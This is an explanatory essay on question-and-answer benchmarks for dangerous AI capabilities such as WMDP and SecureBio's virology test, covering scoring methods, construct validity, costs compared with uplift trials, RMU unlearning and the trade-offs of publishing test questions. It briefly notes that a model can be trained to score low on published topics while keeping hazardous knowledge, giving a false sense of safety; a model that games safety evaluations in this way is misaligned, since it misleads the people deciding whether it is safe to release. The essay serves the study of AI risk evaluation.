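# Question-and-answer datasets as measures of dangerous AI capabilities: strengths and weaknesses

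## What question-and-answer tests of dangerous capabilities are

A question-and-answer test of dangerous capabilities is a fixed set of written questions, each with a reference answer or marking guide. Evaluators put the questions to an AI model and score its answers automatically to find out whether it could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. AI companies run these tests before releasing a model, and government institutes and independent groups run them too. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commits its signatories to assess the severe risks of their general-purpose AI models, and "Q&A sets" come first in its list of example methods.

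The tests are quick and repeatable, and they let evaluators compare models. But answering a question about laboratory work differs from doing the work, and differs even more from helping a stranger complete it.

### Dangerous capabilities and threat models

A dangerous capability is an ability that could let an AI model cause large-scale harm or substantially help someone else cause it. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) gave an early list of nine, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception and long-horizon planning. They were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They proposed different tests for what a model is able to do and what it is inclined to do; a knowledge test provides evidence only about what it is able to do.

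OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, making it the first OpenAI model to reach that level. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 paper from the think tank CSIS, treats a model's ability as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Skill in biology or coding does not meet that standard by itself. For example, a model that explains uranium enrichment well does not give its user centrifuges, but the explanation might help a state that already has them. Evaluators therefore need a threat model, which is a stated account of who might cause harm, by which steps, and where an AI model would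 help.

Developers write these threat models themselves. OpenAI's safety framework requires a plausible causal pathway from a capability to severe harm before the company tracks that capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that OpenAI consults outside experts, but that only an internal group approves the resulting threat models, and it found no independent validation. If the threat model is wrong, a well-made test can measure the wrong thing.

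Evaluators ultimately want to know whether a model makes serious harm more likely than it already was with the internet, textbooks and older models available. Nobody can measure that directly. Capabilities are an imperfect proxy for risk, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes, but they are much easier to evaluate. A proxy is a safe, measurable stand-in for something hazardous or hard to test. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the usual procedure. The developer decides what level of capability could allow misuse, ties that level to a concrete score, and then typically argues that misuse is implausible because the model scores below it. This is a rule-out, an argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability because it fails a test that any dangerous model would pass.

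### The formats

The formats are easiest to compare on a single subject, and bread will do. A multiple-choice question lists several options, of which exactly one is correct:

A baker stirs dried yeast into milk that has just boiled, and the dough does not rise. What is the most likely reason?

- A. The heat killed the yeast.
- B. Milk contains no sugar.
- C. The yeast needed salt.
- D. The dough contained too much water.

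A multi-select question lists several statements, and the model gets the mark only if it chooses every true one and no false one. For the same dough, the statements might be that near-boiling milk kills yeast, that cooling the milk to lukewarm would have prevented the failure, that longer kneading would revive the yeast, and that yeast needs salt to make gas. Only the first two are true.

Open-ended questions take a free-text answer, which a marker compares with a reference answer or guide. The short-answer version is "Why did the dough not rise?", with the reference "heat killed the yeast". A model that replies "the milk was too hot" is right, but a program that looks for matching words would mark it wrong. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) calls this the Key Problem of the field. The same idea can be worded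 in many ways, and the best automatic tools for telling whether two sentences mean the same thing are language models, which are also what is being tested. Multiple choice avoids this problem by allowing only a handful of answers. With open-ended questions, evaluators must trust another model to do the marking or pay people to do it.

In a longer version, the baker describes the whole recipe and asks what went wrong and how to save the batch. The marking guide might require the answer to name the heat as the cause and suggest working fresh yeast into the cooled dough, and fail any answer that only tells the baker to wait. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, marks its 96-question World Class Biology test this way, with criteria for what an answer must and must not contain.

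All of these formats are in use. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports on three models from spring 2025 and found single-select, multi-select, short open-ended and long-form tests. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with question sets that were either multi-select or open-ended.

### Reading off an answer

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To get a multiple-choice answer, evaluators can therefore give the model the question and its lettered options, end the prompt with "Answer:", and check which letter has the highest probability. *PalmX 2025* (2025), a test of knowledge about Arabic and Islamic culture, uses this method. Suppose the probabilities for the bread question are 0.55 for A, 0.20 for C, 0.15 for D and 0.10 for B. The evaluator records A,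 and a model that put 0.99 on A would get the same score.

Evaluators can also rank the full wording of the options. If x is the question and y an answer made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the score of that answer is

log P(y | x) = Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁).

Each extra token normally adds another negative number to an option's score, so shorter options tend to score higher whether or not they are correct. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of university-level mathematics questions, corrects for this by dividing each option's score by its length.

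Both methods need the model's probabilities, which many commercial services hide, as Biderman and colleagues note. The alternative is to let the model write out an answer and then find its choice in the text. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) uses a second language model to find the choice, instructs it not to solve the question itself, and separately counts responses that contain no clear choice or several conflicting ones. Written answers also allow the model to reason before choosing, which matters a good deal for current models. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* used probabilities for models with public weights and written answers for closed ones, so its comparison between the two groups mixes two procedures.

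These details can affect scores more than real differences between models do. Biderman and colleagues gave models the same school science questions in two common prompt styles. In one, the model chooses from lettered options, and in the other, it completes the question with the text of an answer. Mixtral-8x7B scored 81.3% with letters and 56.7% without. Falcon-7B did worse with letters, scoring 25.9%, about what random guessing would give with four options, compared with 40.2% without. These models are old and small, and newer ones are probably less sensitive to prompt style, but a score is still hard to interpret if the evaluators don't report how they obtained it.

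Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions, so when a model refuses some questions, its score depends on how refusals are counted. SecureBio reports that Anthropic's Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions on one test about human pathogens, yet outscored GPT-5.5 on the questions it did answer. Opus 4 scores below 10% if refusals count as wrong, and if they are excluded, its lead is based on less than a tenth of the test.

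A percentage also needs a comparison, since 55% might be poor on one test and higher than any human could score on another. The usual comparison is an expert baseline, the score of human specialists on the same questions under stated conditions. A test is saturated when models score so close to the top that it can no longer distinguish between them.

### Allowing for guesses

Some correct answers are luck. Suppose a model truly knows a share p of the answers and picks at random among k options for the rest. It gets every known answer right, plus one in k of its guesses, so its expected accuracy is

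p + (1 − p)/k.

If a model knows 60% of the answers and guesses at random among four options on the rest, its expected score is 60% plus a quarter of 40%, or 70%. Solving for p, the share of answers the model knows, gives p = (k × accuracy − 1)/(k − 1), where k is the number of options. A score of 25% on four options therefore implies that the model knows none of the answers.

Treating knowledge as all or nothing assumes that the test-writer made every wrong option plausible. If the model can always rule out two of the four options, it guesses correctly half the time when it doesn't know the answer, and a score of 70% implies that it knows only 40% of the answers.

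Multi-select questions are much harder to get right by luck. With m statements there are 2^m ways of choosing, so a blind guess has a 1 in 2^m chance of being right. That is one in 16 for the four statements about dough and one in 1,024 for ten statements. A model that knows the answers to 60% of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest would score 62.5% on four-statement items, compared with 70% on four-option multiple choice. But partial knowledge earns little credit, so a model that scores 50% on a multi-select test may still know a great deal. A model that judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get about 66% of four-statement questions right and only 35% of ten-statement ones.

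### The alternatives

Evaluators also use other methods, and the larger assessments combine several. In an agentic task, the model works over many steps with tools, and evaluators judge it by what it achieves. For example, SecureBio had GPT-5.5 write the code to run a liquid-handling robot. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model, often posing as attackers, and adjust their approach as it responds.

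An uplift trial compares people who have an AI model with people who do not. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a typical design in which one group gets the model, the other gets only web search, and both attempt the same steps. The uplift is how much better people do with the model than with other resources.

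Whichever method evaluators choose, the result depends on elicitation: the prompting, tools and further training they use to bring out a model's best performance.

### From a score to a harm

To infer a risk from a test score, an evaluator needs separate evidence that the score reflects the model's knowledge, that the model can use this knowledge to perform a task, that its performance would help a person, and that this help could lead to harm.

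Suppose a multiple-choice question asks why a loaf came out flat, and a model correctly picks "the heat killed the yeast". The model may know about yeast, or it may have picked that answer because it saw the question in training or because the other options were weak. Even if it does know, a real baker may give a muddled account of the problem, and the model has to think of asking how hot the milk was. Some of what it needs may be tacit knowledge, practical know-how that people learn by doing or from colleagues and seldom write down. Even a model that is excellent at diagnosing problems might not help the baker, who might describe the problem badly, ignore good advice, or do just as well with a cookbook. The bread example is less useful for judging whether a dangerous capability would lead to real harm, which depends on whether someone wants to do harm, can get the materials and escapes detection.

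Statistics help with only part of this. NIST, the US standards institute, has published methods for estimating a model's general accuracy, with its uncertainty, from its results on a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models). But *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) notes that a model that correctly answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on more questions from that set, but that real tasks do not come from the set. A narrow test may overstate a model's ability, or it may miss something the model could do in freer conditions.

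### Construct validity

Psychologists have long faced a version of this problem because they test traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. They use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A spelling test may measure spelling very well but intelligence poorly. If someone presents it as an intelligence test, the error is in that claim rather than in the questions.

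*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how well language-model benchmarks do on this count. The team began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences and used keywords to narrow them to 2,189. A language model screened out the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 522, and 29 expert reviewers selected 445 of those by hand. The reviewers then recorded how each article defined what it was measuring, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its claims.

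Nearly every article had at least one weakness. About 78% defined the ability they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and more than a quarter relied at least partly on material chosen because it was readily available. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. The last figure is the most worrying for dangerous capabilities, because such comparisons help show whether knowledge carries over into performance.

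In the review, two reviewers coding the same article agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Because the review covered conference papers, it may also have missed tests that AI companies build and run without formal peer review, which include many tests of dangerous capabilities. There is no obvious reason to expect these tests to be better documented.

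Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

- define the ability precisely;
- measure that ability and nothing else;
- choose questions that represent the whole range of the task;
- acknowledge the limits of any reused material;
- prepare for the questions leaking into training data;
- use statistics to compare models;
- analyse the errors models make;
- justify the claim that the test is valid.

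They apply these to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and conclude that it is a generally valid test of school mathematics but that treating its scores as a measure of logical reasoning is a problem. Treating a virology quiz as a measure of how much a model could help with a weapon is open to the same objection.

Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but they rarely resemble real use and models can game them. Free-text answers are more realistic but harder and more expensive to mark.

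## Why these tests are cheap to run and what they cost to build

Developers keep using question sets despite these weaknesses, largely because they are fast and cheap to run. Software marks the answers, and nobody has to recruit volunteers or book a laboratory. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes using standard software to give the model all 408 questions of WMDP-Chem, a multiple-choice test of chemistry knowledge relevant to weapons. The report warns that a high score would not by itself show that the model could make such weapons, and for biological weapons the developers also rely on an uplift trial.

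A question-and-answer test costs very little to run, but writing one can cost as much as a laboratory experiment. The overall cost per model therefore depends on how many models are tested with it.

### What a run costs

GPQA Diamond has the same form as question-and-answer tests of dangerous capabilities, though it isn't one itself, and its running costs are public. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its four-option questions, and Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists 198 of them. OpenRouter, a company that routes requests to many AI models, publishes the average cost of each answer on its *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard. In November 2026, the ten highest-scoring models cost between 2 and 33 cents per question and took between 26 seconds and two and a half minutes. Running the full set once therefore costs about $4 to $65, and it need not take long because evaluators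 can send many questions at once.

Models that reason at length cost more to test. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an average cost per task of $0.82 for GPT-6 Astra at its lowest reasoning effort and $3.26 at its highest, and $7.63 for Claude Fable 5.1. At the two higher prices, a 322-question test would cost about $1,050 or $2,460 per model. These estimates are probably too high for a question set, because the company's index also includes long agentic tasks.

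Agentic tests vary much more in price. Some are as cheap as question sets. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), a test of security analysis, complete runs of the ten best models cost $2 to $50 each. *SecProbe* (2026) budgets about $5,000 to try 353 software-security tasks once with every pairing of nine models and two agent programs, or roughly 80 cents an attempt. Others cost far more. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports up to $2,829 for one run of GAIA, a test of general assistants, and about $9,500 for PaperBench, in which a model has to reproduce published research.

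The harder the task, the more evaluators have to spend to find out whether a model can do it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt at its cyber tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, but a reliable estimate takes many tasks and several attempts at each. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when AISI raised the budget from 10 million tokens to 50 million, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as failures.

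The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports a rough rule from the institute's later work: an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions on an hour's task, and billions on a week's task. Short questions largely don't need such large token budgets. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that graders mark against doctors' criteria, every model stopped improving within the standard budget.

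Question sets are also easier to shrink than agentic tests. Hugging Face describes research in which evaluators cut the computing needed for a large collection of fixed tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. For agentic tests, the best reduction was a factor of 2 to 3.5. But a ranking isn't enough for a safety decision that depends on whether a model has passed a particular score.

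### Results before release

The speed of these tests may matter more than their low cost. Luca Righetti, who co-authored the largest wet-lab uplift trial so far, writes in a post for the evaluation group METR that companies typically have days or a few weeks between the end of training and planned release. Outside testers can have less time, and some told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that they now get days instead of weeks, often with a capped connection to the model that they share with other testers. A test of a few hundred questions fits into that window, even if it has to be repeated because something went wrong.

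A trial with human participants takes more work to run than a question-and-answer test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 beginners and 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The organisers needed ethics approval, safety training for every participant, a laboratory, and firewalls to keep the comparison group from using AI tools. Righetti says that setting it up took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out during the eight weeks alone.

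Writing a good question set also takes a long time, so it is faster than a trial only if the set is ready before the model is. Evaluators who discover a new concern a week before release would save little time by writing questions instead of running a trial.

### The same questions for every model

A fixed set of questions also lets evaluators give the same test to models from different companies, which is hard to arrange with red-teamers or volunteers. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses such a comparison to argue that a new coding model adds little risk beyond what is already available. On 1,273 biology questions, the new model scored 78.1%, while three existing open models scored between 83.2% and 86.4%. On 408 chemistry questions, it scored 64.6%, and the weakest of the other three scored 65.9%.

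The margins of error are different for the two subjects. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The margin of error is roughly 2.3 percentage points for the new model in biology and 4.6 in chemistry. The biology gap is therefore real, but the chemistry gap of 1.3 points could easily be chance. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions, which cost little to run once someone has written them.

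Outsiders can check a developer's figures in the same way. Epoch AI, a research group, reruns GPQA Diamond itself and compares the results with developers' announced scores. Such checks were already becoming expensive for small organisations in 2025. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that OpenAI's o1 produced more than 44 million tokens on seven common tests that year. These checks are still far easier than repeating an uplift trial. Agentic tests are between the two in difficulty, because a model's score depends on its budget, and AISI warns that tight budgets can make comparisons between models unequal.

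Asking models the same questions over the years also shows how scores change. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio* grant listing includes $18,550 for an online dashboard that tracks models' scores on biology tests, which is very little for a continuous record. When a test becomes too easy, evaluators can continue the record by giving some models both the old test and its replacement.

### What it costs to write the questions

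The cost of a question depends on who writes it and how thoroughly it is checked. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) spent over $200,000, or about $48 per question, on 4,157 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity for *The WMDP Benchmark*. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, and at least two experts from different organisations checked every one.

The Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's test of practical troubleshooting in virology, has only 322 questions, many of them built around laboratory photographs. Righetti estimates that it cost $0.4 million, or more than $1,200 a question. The expert baseline can cost extra. Open Philanthropy gave SecureBio another $37,000 to measure how well a group of experts working together does on the same test.

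Righetti puts the cost of building LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, at $2.9 million. The figure probably comes from a grant to the test's maker, FutureHouse, since Open Philanthropy's *FutureHouse Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development* lists $2,946,250 over two years. The grant was for "benchmarks" in the plural, so $2.9 million is better read as an upper limit for LAB-Bench alone.

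The wet-lab trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* puts the usual cost of a benchmark at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars and that of a well-powered trial at millions. WMDP and the virology test fit the benchmark range, but LAB-Bench may not.

So few participants finished the core tasks that, by Hong and colleagues' calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. At the comparison group's success rate of 6.6%, an 80% chance would have required a little over 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part. A well-powered trial would therefore have cost well over $1.9 million, though less than four times as much, since many of the costs are fixed.

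Realistic cyber tests can be expensive to build too. Axios reports that a client asked the testing company EquiStamp for a benchmark in which models exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw sells for $50,000 to $100,000, so four could cost as much as all of WMDP. Tasks cost far less when a model can write them. *SecProbe* generates its tasks this way for about 64 cents each.

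### Sharing the cost between models

Suppose a test costs B to build and R to run on one model, and evaluators use it on n models before it saturates. The cost of each model's result is then

B/n + R.

For the virology test, the cost of building it (B) is $400,000, and the cost of running it on one model (R) is about $1,050 at GPT-6 Astra's highest price. If the test lasts for 20 models, each result costs about $21,000, of which running the test accounts for 5%. If it saturates after five models, each result costs about $81,000. The number of models is an assumption, but it affects the cost per result far more than the price of tokens does.

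| | Cost to build or carry out | Per model, if it covers 5 | Per model, if it covers 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | over $200,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | about $400,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| LAB-Bench | up to $2.9 million | $580,000 | $145,000 |
| Wet-lab trial | $1.9 million | $380,000 | $95,000 |

The table leaves out running costs, which makes the trial look better than it should. Righetti is right that adding another model to a trial is easy once the participants are there. Hong and colleagues gave one group access to all the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, roughly ten in all, and added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out. But participants could switch between models, so the trial measured the effect of the whole collection. Opus 4.1 became available only in the final week, so the result contains almost no information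 about it. Measuring each model separately would require a separate group for each, and the organisers had planned on about 75 people per group.

Righetti also argues that the costs look closer when spread over time. If much of a test's value lies in showing that models are worse than experts, and models overtake the experts within months, someone has to keep paying for new tests. The figures only partly support this. Replacing the virology test every six months would cost $0.8 million a year, compared with $1.9 million for one trial a year or $3.8 million for the two that Righetti recommends. The test would need replacing every two and a half months to cost as much as an annual trial. At LAB-Bench's upper price, a test that lasts about 18 months costs as much as an annual trial. The actual gap between versions was not far from that, since LAB-Bench dates from 2024 and Laurent (2026) announced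 its successor in *LABBench2* in February 2026.

The strength of Righetti's argument depends on how long a test stays useful, which varies with its purpose. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outscoring 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, so the virology test was of almost no use to anyone who wanted it only to show that models were worse than experts. Righetti's argument is very strong in that case. It is weaker for someone who wants to compare new models with old ones, because a test can still distinguish between models long after they have passed the experts. SecureBio says that tests typically last a few model generations.

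Trials go out of date as well. A trial that finds no uplift is weak evidence about a much stronger model released two months later. As a reader's comment on SecureBio's post points out, a trial that finds uplift should hold up better, because later models will presumably be at least as helpful. The trial also measured how well beginners do without AI. That had been a major point of disagreement, and new models don't change the result.

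Righetti thinks the main obstacle to more trials is a shortage of people who can run them. Companies could jointly provide the money, and to some extent they already do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* lists support for both the virology test and the wet-lab trial.

### Evidence per dollar

SecureBio ranks the evidence about AI and biological risk in four tiers. The lowest tier is theoretical arguments, including expert interviews and forecasts. These cost little and persuaded the first funders, but they rarely convince sceptics. Tests of models are the second tier, and real-world uplift trials are the third. The highest tier is actual attacks or near misses involving AI. Even those might not be conclusive, since investigators would have to work out whether the attacker could have managed without the model.

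SecureBio argues that tests give the most evidence per dollar. It compares them to laboratory studies of a drug, which come between a theory of how the drug works and a clinical trial in patients. SecureBio builds such tests, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Its category of tests is also much broader than question sets, since it includes agentic tasks and long interviews by experts. SecureBio considers a realistic agentic task better evidence than a multiple-choice test of college virology. Its claim is therefore more convincing for tests in general than for the cheapest ones.

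A test that is cheap to run can still mislead if it measures the wrong thing. Adding questions makes a score more precise without making it more relevant, and SecureBio concedes that the link between test scores and potential harm is "poorly understood".

The price per unit of evidence also doesn't account for the harm a wrong result can do. If a test wrongly clears a model that could help someone start an epidemic, the $1.9 million saved on a trial is trivial by comparison. False alarms are less serious, but they can lead companies to block legitimate scientific questions.

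SecureBio argues that people who dismiss these tests are asking for evidence that would take more money and time than budgets and release schedules allow. It adds that expensive evidence can also mislead, because a trial with the wrong participants or badly chosen tasks may find nothing simply because it could not have detected the risk. These are good reasons to keep running the tests, but they don't make a low-quality test more informative.

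In practice, SecureBio and Righetti want much the same approach. Companies would run cheap tests on every model, and occasional large trials would check those tests. Righetti adds that this works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after a trial produces worrying results. A company that has published a model's weights cannot take them back.

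## Testing hazardous knowledge without publishing it

The most direct way to find out whether a model knows how to make a biological weapon is to ask it for instructions and compare its reply with correct ones. But anyone who published that test would also be publishing the correct instructions, and Bricman notes in *Hashmarks* (2023) that the questions and answers together would amount to a public FAQ on the subject.

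Test-writers can keep questions about hazardous knowledge secret, or they can publish questions about related topics that are safe to discuss. Li and colleagues took the second approach with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). The revised set has 3,668 four-option questions, down from 4,157 in the first release.

### Asking about something nearby

Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest is general knowledge, such as the fact that ransomware is a type of malware, which they want models to keep. The highest is knowledge that would directly help an attacker, such as how to take down a power grid. The questions in WMDP cover the middle level, which includes expert virology and software reverse engineering, and a model's score on them serves as an estimate of its knowledge at the highest level.

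The questions in the middle level cover precursors, neighbours or components of the hazardous knowledge. Suppose a bakery wants to find out whether a rival knows its secret rye recipe without revealing it. The bakery could ask how to keep a sourdough starter alive, which anyone making the loaf would need to know first (a precursor). It could also ask about a similar loaf that is already in cookbooks (a neighbour), or about part of the process, such as what steam does to a crust (a component). A rival who can't answer any of these questions probably doesn't have the recipe, although someone who had copied it word for word might fail too. Answering them all wouldn't prove that the rival has the recipe, because a good baker might be able to do that without it.

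WMDP treats published research on making pathogens more dangerous as a precursor to creating new ones. Chemistry topics such as synthesis contain both harmless and very sensitive questions, so the question-writers chose questions close to the boundary between the two. A cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a way to infect its target, and the writers asked about components like these separately. They preferred components mainly useful for attack, because they also wanted researchers to use WMDP to remove knowledge from models, and removing defensive knowledge would hurt legitimate users.

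### From threat models to questions

The writers began with a threat model for each subject and divided it into stages.

| Subject | Stages of an attack | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | planning, design, building, testing, learning from the results, release | 1,273 |
| Chemistry | obtaining materials, synthesis, purification and checking, transport, deployment | 408 |
| Cybersecurity | reconnaissance, finding flaws and preparing an attack on them, exploitation, keeping control afterwards | 1,987 |

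They then wrote questions that an attacker might face at these stages, but did not cover the stages evenly. In cybersecurity, 1,242 questions (63%) are about finding flaws and preparing attacks. Li and colleagues focused on this stage because it is often the hardest for attackers and because language models are good at sifting through large amounts of unstructured data. Only 20 questions are about reconnaissance. If a model gets half of those right, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points, so WMDP alone provides little information about that stage. In chemistry, 127 of the 408 questions test general knowledge of the materials, and only 19 test purification.

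Safety also limited what the writers could cover. The biology questions on planning draw on historical weapons programmes and published research, and those on testing ask how scientists measure the characteristics of a virus. For the questions on releasing an agent, the writers relied on historical cases and deliberately added nothing about spreading pandemic agents. A model's biology score is therefore weak evidence of what it knows about release, a step that an attacker would have to get right. Li and colleagues also say that the questions on building mostly cover knowledge that a low-skilled person could readily find online. These questions are safer to publish, but a model could score well on them while knowing little beyond what a search engine could supply.

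### Removing sensitive questions

Li and colleagues asked experts to flag any question they judged sensitive, and immediately removed all flagged questions. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two further experts checked each question in those subjects. The current set has 1,681 such questions, which means at least 3,362 extra judgements. Outside lawyers then helped check the set against US export controls.

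Letting one expert remove a question is sensible when a mistake could do serious harm. But this rule probably also removes many of the questions that would best measure dangerous knowledge. Some risk also remains, since the questions left in the set still show which topics experts worry about. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the set might inadvertently serve as a roadmap for misuse.

### Whether the public questions track the sensitive ones

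Li and colleagues set aside 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish. They used these to check whether models' scores on the public questions also reflect their knowledge of more hazardous material.

The check involved unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge from a model. Their method, called RMU, alters the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads each token. It minimises

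average of ‖M(t) − c·u‖² over hazardous text + α × average of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖² over ordinary text.

Here M(t) is the activation at token t of the model being trained, M₀(t) is the original model's activation, u is a fixed random direction, and c and α are constants. The first term pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards a large, meaningless value. The second keeps its activations on ordinary text, here Wikipedia articles, close to the original model's.

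Li and colleagues applied the method to Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and tested the original and unlearned versions on both sets of questions. Each version scored about the same on the 122 private questions as on the public biology set. They concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

The result is some evidence for that conclusion. If the private questions had required very different knowledge, the original model might have done much worse on them, or unlearning might have left its score on them unchanged, but neither happened. However, the comparison involves only two versions of one small model and 122 private questions. At the original model's public score of 63.7%, the margin of error on the private set is about 8.5 points, so the two scores could look similar even if the private questions were moderately harder.

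The unlearned model is weaker evidence than it seems, because unlearning also removed a lot of harmless virology. Li and colleagues report its effect on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, in which random guessing earns 25%:

| Test | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7% | 31.2% |
| MMLU virology | 52.4% | 25.9% |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1% | 63.2% |
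| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1% | 57.1% |

A model that has to guess the answers to introductory virology questions will do badly on any virology test. Its low scores on both a sensitive and a non-sensitive question set therefore don't show that the two sets measure the same hazardous knowledge.

The two sets also have the same format and came from the same group of writers, since the 122 questions were part of WMDP until the experts removed them. A model that is good at this group's multiple-choice questions would do well on both. A stronger check would compare many models of differing ability and use sensitive questions from other writers, preferably in another format. It should include models that have a lot of knowledge of ordinary virology but little of the hazardous kind, if anyone can find or train them, because their proxy scores are the most likely to be misleading.

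### The science-quiz objection

Ho and Berg argue in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025) that many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz more than laboratory work. They consider SecureBio's virology troubleshooting test much more informative about biological risk.

Ho and Berg also suggest that WMDP might look like this because it was meant partly to test unlearning, which may not have required questions that resemble practical work. Someone checking whether a method has erased a field of knowledge needs broad coverage and cheap, automatic marking, and quiz questions provide both. Li and colleagues would probably dispute part of the criticism, since they say some of their questions test knowledge needed to troubleshoot experiments. Still, a question set that is good for comparing unlearning methods may not be good for deciding whether a model is safe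 to release. A developer who uses WMDP to make that decision needs evidence beyond its success in comparing unlearning methods.

### Public or private

Before WMDP, most tests of hazardous knowledge were private. Li and colleagues argue that this held back research, because outsiders could neither measure the problem nor test solutions to it. With a public set, they can do both. For example, anyone can follow the instructions on Inspect Evals' *WMDP* page to install the questions and run them on a model.

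Outsiders can also inspect public questions and judge their quality. Ho and Berg could criticise WMDP because they could read it. They had much more trouble assessing Anthropic's private trial of whether Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. People using only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set one threshold at five times that, or 125%. Ho and Berg could not tell whether a score above 100% was possible, because Anthropic had published neither the marking guide nor the range of scores. They accept that some secrecy prevents misuse, but say that details like the range of possible scores are hardly hazardous. They add that companies have an incentive to under-test or under-report these risks, and that outsiders rarely learn how one company's model performs on another company's private test.

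The main cost of publishing, apart from the hazard, is that the questions can end up in training data. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, describes the same conflict for harmless questions: publication makes results easier to check, but later models may learn the answers. Suppose a model would get 60% of a test right on its own, but it memorised a random fifth of the questions in training. Its score will be

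60% + 0.2 × 40% = 68%.

The extra eight points could make a new model look more capable than an older one that never saw the questions. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends keeping tests out of training data. It considers a new question different enough from a leaked one if spotting the connection between them is harder than answering the new question from scratch.

When test questions leak into training data, scores rise. This makes developers look better than they should on most benchmarks, but on tests of dangerous capabilities it makes their models look more dangerous than they are, so the usual error is a false alarm. Publishing the questions can also make a model look too safe, because a developer can train it to do badly on the published topics while leaving other hazardous knowledge intact. Li and colleagues warn that unlearning on WMDP alone may create a false sense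 of safety.

### Keeping part of a test back

Test-writers can get some of the benefits of both approaches by publishing part of a test. *M-GATE* keeps every scored question private but publishes its methods and ten to twenty sample grammar questions per language, none of which was ever in the scored set. *QuArch* (2025), a test of computer architecture, is more open. Researchers who agree to its conditions can use most of the questions, but a representative subset stays hidden. They must submit their model for testing on the hidden questions before it can appear on the leaderboard. If a model does much better on the questions it could have seen than on the hidden ones, leakage is a likely explanation.

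This comparison works only if the two subsets are equally hard. The experts chose the 122 private WMDP questions for being sensitive, so these may differ in difficulty from the public ones and would be a poor check for leakage. Withholding a random sample of publishable questions would have been better.

Another option is to replace the questions regularly. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes software that writes new questions every six months from the research papers published in that time, for example by removing sentences and asking the model to restore them. This takes little work for ordinary science, but experts would have to screen every new batch of questions on hazardous subjects. Restoring missing sentences also doesn't show that a model knows how to carry out an attack.

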